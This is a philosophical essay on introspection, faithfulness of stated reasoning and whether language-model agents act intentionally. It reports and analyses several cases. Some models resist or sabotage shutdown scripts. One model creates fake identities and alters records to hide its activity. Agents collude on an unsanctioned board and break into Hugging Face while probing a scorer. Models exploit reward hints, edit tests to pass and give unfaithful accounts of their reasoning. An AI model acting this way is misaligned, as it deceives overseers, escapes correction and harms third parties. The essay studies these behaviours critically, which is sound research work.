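If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider who sees the same evidence should explain a person's choices about as well as she can. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Each participant chose between two rental homes 100 times. The homes differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. She then reported how much weight she had given each respect, and the researchers compared her report with the weights they worked out from her choices.

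The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films, so participants were not just inferring their weights from their choices. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes.

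These conditions were favourable, because the choices laid out the relevant considerations in advance and the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they chose. Even so, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. A shopper choosing among stockings on a table, by contrast, wouldn't think of weighing their position. People seem to be fairly good at saying which of the considerations in front of them counted, but poor at detecting influences they wouldn't regard as considerations.

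That is more favorable to ordinary explanations than the stocking study was, but it doesn't quite support Schroeder. If a person's reasons were whatever she would sincerely say they were, she could not be wrong about them. Schroeder could reply that Morris and colleagues measured causes, not reasons. But if a woman says she chose homes for their kitchens, when kitchens made no difference to her hundred choices, most of us would say she was wrong about her reasons.

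### What models leave out

Similar experiments are easier to repeat on language models, because the same model can answer the same question with and without some influence. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often and wrote out reasoning to support it. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". A model normally explained that this is part of football and answered correctly. With the biased examples, it suggested that the phrase came from American football or golf and called the sentence implausible. Of 426 explanations that supported biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern in the examples.

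Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long chains of thought before they answer, also often fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint revealed which wrong answers would earn a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Newer models may have different rates.

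Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A model that doesn't mention a hint it was given may still be faithful about the rest of its reasoning, since the hint may have led it to an argument that then produced the answer, much as position may have made the stockings look finer. Researchers can test whether the written argument produced the answer by altering the argument and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that whether the answer changed depended heavily on the task.

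### How a model adds 36 and 59

The Anthropic researchers who studied the rhyming model also studied how the model adds. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates the total at 92, while another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign that the network had used this method, which is the one children learn at school.

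This explanation is a false answer to the question "How did you get that?", though it correctly justifies 95. Someone who remembered the answer to 13 times 25 could likewise write out a correct calculation they hadn't used. The model probably learned to explain sums from people's explanations, and separately developed its own way of doing them while training to predict text. So it justified its answer after the fact, when the user had asked how it reached that answer.

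People can't describe everything their brains do either. Someone who is asked how she recalled her mother's maiden name can only say that it came to her, and nobody concludes that she doesn't know her reasons. It is likewise not obvious that the model treats the network's rough estimate as a reason to write "95". The model's mistake was to describe steps it hadn't taken, when "it just came to me" would have been closer to the truth.

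Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The same researchers gave the model a calculation too hard for it and told it that a user had got 4. The model wrote out steps that ended in 4, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find the intermediate number it needed.

### Models that describe themselves correctly

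Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained GPT-4o to prefer risky options, using examples that never described this preference. When they later asked about its attitude to risk, without showing it examples of its choices, it described itself with words such as "bold". A version trained to prefer safe options described itself as "cautious". A model trained to write insecure code also tended to report that its code was insecure.

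The models can't have worked this out by rereading their choices, since the prompt contained none. But the training that made risky choices more likely may also have made the word "bold" more likely, without the word depending on any knowledge of the choices. A general tendency also isn't a reason for a particular choice. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues came closer to testing whether models know their reasons in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to weigh the features of flats, loans and holidays in randomly chosen ways, and the models could report the weights with some accuracy. Training the models on correct reports made them more accurate, even about weights they had not practised reporting.

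A different experiment resembles choice blindness. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey gave a model a sentence about a crooked painting and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the word "bread" into its reply himself. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the exchange, but added activity representing "bread" to the network at a point before the word appeared. With this change, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes made up a reason for it.

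The text was the same in both versions, so the different answers must have come from the planted activity. This partly answers the worry that a model explaining itself has only the text to go on, as any other model would. The model seems to compare what it wrote with what was active in it beforehand. But that might be a narrow check on whether a word was expected, and it doesn't show *why* the model would have chosen the word. The reason it invented for "bread" did not explain why the word was there.

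Lindsey stressed that such abilities are unreliable. In a related test, the best model detected and named a planted concept only about 20% of the time. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reached the same rate with a much smaller open model, but its success collapsed when they changed the form of the question. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied the representations that a model can put into words. Even if a model can name such a representation, it may not have produced the behaviour, just as Larry can name his desire for a soda whether or not that desire caused his action.

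### Reasons and words

An agent can have a reason without being able to put it into words. Huck could not have said why he protected Jim, and the people whom Morris and colleagues found to be worse than chance at reporting how they weighed size against traffic were still weighing the two. Giving a reason also doesn't prove that someone had it, since people can explain choices they never made. A coding agent that edits a test without explanation may therefore have had a reason, and even a good explanation may cite a reason the agent didn't have.

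The explanation is still useful because researchers can test it. They can ask a second model to explain the edit from the same record and compare the two explanations, as Morris and colleagues compared people's explanations with observers'. If the agent's explanation predicts its later edits no better than the second model's does, there is no sign that the agent knows anything about its reasons that an observer would not.

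## Whether language-model agents act intentionally: the dispute since 2023

An agent might act for reasons even if it knows no more about those reasons than an observer does. But it must have something like the beliefs, desires and intentions we use to explain what people do, and since 2023 philosophers have disputed whether language models have any. Those who think they do usually argue that such states best explain the models' behaviour. Their opponents point to some feature of human intentions that a model's output seems to lack.

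### Desires that change with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have desires. On one view they discuss, which they trace to Dennett and Davidson, a system desires the goals its actions promote, and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. So a system whose behaviour was too disorganised to promote any goal could represent the world without having desires.

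Some of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT offered more if it had already played the other role. This may show strategy, but the earlier round was also part of the text the model was continuing, and it could have made a larger number more probable without any thought about the other player.

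Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and debug code in several files, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitate partly because a user sets the agent's goal and each session starts without memories of the last. Neither point seems decisive, since Anscombe's guest hangs up his hat because his host tells him to, and a woman with amnesia can make tea on purpose.

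They take instability more seriously. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two replies. The first is that each session may produce a different agent, so the one playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another wrote yesterday. The second is that all the sessions may share a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model tells different users different things without believing them.

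Separate agents for different tasks would explain why goals differ between chess and poetry. But if every rewording of the same request also produced a new agent, no evidence could show that an agent was unstable. The goal of pleasing the user fits almost any answer, so it explains little unless it predicts which users get which answers. Goldstein and Levinstein propose measuring how consistent a model's strategy in a game stays when the prompt changes. A strategy that stayed consistent across many changes would be evidence of a goal on either view.

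Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a shorter argument, which *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) summarises. We routinely and reliably say that a chatbot has answered our question. Answering a question takes beliefs and intentions, they argue, so the chatbot has both. But someone who doubts that the chatbot has beliefs can reverse the argument and conclude that it has not, strictly speaking, answered anything, just as a calculator doesn't when it "gives the answer" to a sum.

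### When nothing else explains the behaviour

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will: the system acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternatives to choose from, and those states control what it does. He thinks an AI system meets them if we have good explanatory reasons to think so. He borrows this approach from Dennett's intentional stance, but he treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things fall, but gravity is not just a useful way of talking.

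List does not count a chess computer or a thermostat as a choosing agent, since we can explain what either does without mentioning choice. We could in principle explain the chess computer's moves with a rule that gives one next position for each position on the board. He thinks we can't explain why people vote or keep promises without mentioning their beliefs and goals, and the same may be true of complex AI systems.

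This seems to make agency depend on our ignorance, since the coding agent would apparently stop being an agent if researchers traced every step in the network that led to an edit. List can answer that a complete account of a voter's neurons would not show that she had no reason for her vote, because the two explanations describe her at different levels. But then it is less clear why the rule for the chess computer counts against its agency. List concedes in a footnote that if we have to mention the computer's objective function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice.

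His condition of control is easier to test. An intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of an arm if the arm would have stayed down without it and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. For the coding agent, researchers would have to find a goal whose removal stops the edit. But this test can mislead when there is a reserve motive, as it could with Larry's trip to the barber.

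### Degrees and kinds of agency

Other philosophers deny that the question has a yes-or-no answer. According to Millière and Buckner, Leonard Dung treats agency as having several dimensions, and language models pursue objectives but score low on autonomy because they wait for prompts. Butlin, whose definition of agency requires a system to be sensitive to the consequences of its outputs, now distinguishes agency from having desires. To have desires, a system must have learned a coherent set of goals and use them in practical reasoning. Millière and Buckner think that many language-model agents arguably qualify as agents in Butlin's sense, but that most lack desires because designers specify their goals.

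In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) sorts agents by kind rather than degree. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation is a conventional example of a collective, legal, non-human agent. An AI system with legal agency of its own would be individual, legal and non-human, a combination Fourie calls controversial. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent.

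The typology shows that a court could treat an AI system as an agent without first deciding whether it has a mind, since legal agents can change rights and duties by unintentional acts as well as intentional ones. For the same reason, legal agency would not show that the system did anything on purpose. Dung's scores similarly do not show whether a particular act was intentional, since even an agent that plans well may edit a test out of habit.

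### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. On this view, a responsible agent commits itself to what it does and takes the act as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is merely faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it.

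Keshet argues that language models, like the thermometer, respond to causes and do not act for reasons. Software picks each fragment of a model's text by a weighted random draw, which Keshet does not count as a choice. In Keshet's view, a model that writes out several lines of reasoning and picks the most consistent is still not acting for a reason, because it produces the reasoning in the same way and does not recognise any of it *as* a reason.

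Keshet is right about random draws, but the case for machine agency does not depend on them. List points out that his friends can predict he will order a non-alcoholic drink, and he still chooses it. Developers can also make the model pick the most probable fragment every time, which removes the randomness without obviously making the model more or less of an agent.

The rest of the argument relies on how models learn and produce text. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model does nothing but predict text from the fact that its first round of training rewarded prediction. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but people can have other aims, such as cooling a room when they open a window. Keshet also says that training involves no sampling. That is true of the first round, but not of reinforcement learning, in which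 a model learns from its own sampled attempts.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Keshet replies that producing similar outputs from similar inputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and experiments that alter a network's internal states provide evidence about that. Keshet can still ask what would make such a state meaningful to the model. No experiment so far answers this, though it is also unclear what experiment would answer it for a dog.

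Even if Keshet's argument succeeds, it does not show that models never act intentionally. A cat stalks a bird on purpose, and nobody holds it morally responsible. List likewise thinks that great apes choose what they do without being moral agents.

Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, question whether language models are agents at all, not only whether they are morally responsible. According to Fourie, enactivists require an agent to maintain its own boundary, have standards that come from what it needs to continue existing, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents. The three requirements reasonably describe what a bacterium has and a thermostat lacks. But a creature can meet them without acting for reasons, and we would need a further argument to show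 that acting for reasons requires meeting them.

### Whose purpose it is

Another objection is that an AI agent's behaviour has a purpose, but the purpose belongs to people. Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, describes a robot's agency as part of a collaboration in which humans initiate, supervise and manage what it does. List replies that a system that acts only when someone activates it can still be an agent while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is dormant. He adds that a drone guarding a coastline could respond for months to threats that nobody had defined in advance.

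The coding agent's edit is a harder case for Nyholm. The user wanted a working program, and so did the developers who built the tests into training. If the purpose of the edit was to make a broken program pass the tests, neither the user nor the developers had that purpose. The developers may have caused it by rewarding the wrong thing, but they could do so without sharing it, just as a parent who rewards a child for an empty plate may cause her to feed her dinner to the dog without wanting her to.

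The question of whose act it is also arises when the agent reports that all the tests pass. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. Models trained only to predict text do not meet the first requirement. Models that developers have tuned for correctness may meet it, but they do not meet the second.

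In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) describes Butlin and Viebahn as denying that models can form intentions. However, the two requirements leave room for a model that has intentions but cannot make assertions. Tiehen takes no stand on intentions in general and denies only that models can have intentions *about mental states*. On an account inspired by the philosopher P. F. Strawson, someone who asserts that it is raining intends to make a listener believe it by getting the listener to recognise that intention. The speaker therefore needs an idea of what beliefs and intentions are, which Tiehen thinks includes an idea of what they cause.

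Tiehen doubts that models can have any idea of causes. Church records from Murcia in Spain show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. This is probably because droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain, but the correlation alone is also consistent with prayer causing rain. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen argues that a system cannot learn causes from correlations unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard language models start with none.

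This applies less clearly to a coding agent, which can test what causes what by changing a line, running the program and seeing what happens. If Tiehen is right, his conclusion affects only what the agent tells its user. An agent that can't intend its user to believe anything can't lie to her about the tests, but it might still have edited them on purpose.

Some philosophers look for a middle position. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes that chatbots are "proto-assertors", which do something close to asserting. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from the widely held view that chatbots have no intention to communicate, and explains our dealings with them as a kind of fiction. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* reports that a common proposal is to hold owners responsible for what their chatbots say. But it argues that there is a responsibility gap different from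 those usually discussed, because the commitments people make in speech are between the particular speakers. For example, when the agent tells a user that the tests pass, the company that owns the agent usually knows nothing about her program.

### The network, the character or the whole system

If something did edit the test on purpose, it could have been the network, the character the network plays, or the whole system, including its tools.

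The network is unlikely to have this particular intention. The same fixed set of numbers may serve thousands of conversations at once, helping White in one chess game and Black in another, so the network would have to want both sides to win. It may still have general tendencies, such as the preference for risk that researchers trained into GPT-4o.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, which helps explain why its apparent beliefs change so easily with the prompt. An actor who plays Othello isn't jealous and kills nobody. But if a model plays a careless programmer and its commands run on a real computer, they can really change a file. The role may explain the style of the act, but it doesn't make the act pretended, just as an actor who stabbed a colleague with a real knife could not say that only Othello had done it.

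List attributes agency to the AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it, just as we say that a woman, not her brain, voted. For a coding agent, the whole system includes the text so far, the tools and any notes it keeps in files. Including the text partly explains how the system could commit to a plan, although Iwan Williams found commitment lacking in the network's internal states. The network may assign two plans similar probabilities, but once one is in the text, every later step depends on it. The whole system during one session therefore seems the best candidate for an agent that edits a test on purpose. On this view, the same network could be a different agent if it had different tools or notes.

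### Chimpanzees and transcripts

A claim about why an agent did something goes beyond the claim that it acted. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research into whether AI systems scheme with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They find that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, were too ready to see human traits in the apes, and had no strong theory of what they were testing. They recommend that AI researchers avoid the same mistakes.

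The ape research shows how an anecdote can mislead. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

Fourie describes a similar anecdote. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities during a security test, tried to get a person to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered the record of its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. Fourie calls this "anecdotal evidence" of goals that nobody programmed. The natural reading is that the model altered the record to avoid being caught. One could test this by measuring how often it alters records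 when nobody has challenged it, or when the alteration hides nothing.

### Resisting shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, made such comparisons possible in 2025. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems on a simulated computer and told them to continue until they received a message that they were done. They also told the models to allow a shutdown if a message announced one. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would start a shutdown script. In an early set of tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Without the instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro also sabotaged the script in 9 of 100 runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3.

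The models may have sabotaged the shutdown to finish their task rather than to survive, since their instructions told them to finish the problems and they could not do so if the machine shut down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this possibility in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. Because written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model's behavior, they also changed the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini then stopped sabotaging the shutdown. When the researchers removed the conflict and asked the models only to shut themselves down, the models always did.

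For those models in that setting, this rules out a drive to survive strong enough to override a clear instruction, but not a weaker one. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every case. In a larger study of thirteen models, Palisade reported that some sabotaged the script in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate depended on how clearly the instructions were worded and on whether they suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

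Palisade's researchers suggested that models may instead have sabotaged shutdown because training rewarded them more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. The sabotage would then be a trained habit, and the models might not be trying to finish the remaining problems at all. Changing the priority of shutdown doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a clearer instruction could also suppress a habit. Telling the model that the remaining problems no longer count would be more informative. A model that wanted to finish them for their own sake or for credit would have less reason to interfere, while a habit of removing obstacles might continue.

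What counts as self-preservation also depends on what the self is. The script would have stopped the simulated computer and ended the task, but the network would have remained on the company's servers. A model might not know this, and people can try to save themselves from dangers that aren't real. But a session resisting its own end would have a different goal from a network resisting deletion, and the experiment tested only something like the first.

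### Breaking into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their computer security skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing answer keys.

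The investigators could examine both what the agents wrote and what they did. Messages that agents send one another during a task are better evidence of motive than explanations they give later when asked, because other agents act on the messages. But the messages are not proof, since a model can write one thing and do another.

METR's judgement counts against the most obvious explanation, that the agents mainly wanted the answers. It does not rule out that they wanted a higher score. A student who finds out how an exam is marked usually cares about her mark, and the agents could have studied the scorer to raise their score, the same reason they might have stolen the answers. If agents certain of full marks still investigated the scorer, this would suggest that they wanted to understand it for its own sake.

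Many agents may also have joined without either motive, by imitation, much as Nim repeated his teachers' signs. For an agent that had read dozens of messages about the attack, joining was the natural continuation of the text. Comparing the agents that joined with the roughly 500 that did not could help distinguish imitation from motive. If agents joined in proportion to how many messages they had read, whatever their own task required, imitation would be the better explanation. A motive would be more likely if, among agents that had read the same messages, only those with something to learn about the scorer joined.

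It is also unclear whose motive METR's judgement describes. List thinks that suitably organised groups, such as corporations, can be agents, and Fourie cites the view that a group with a procedure for making decisions differs from a random collection of people. If the agents used the board to agree on a plan and then followed it, the group might have had a purpose of its own. If each agent joined only because others had, there may have been some 700 acts with various motives or none, and no group purpose.
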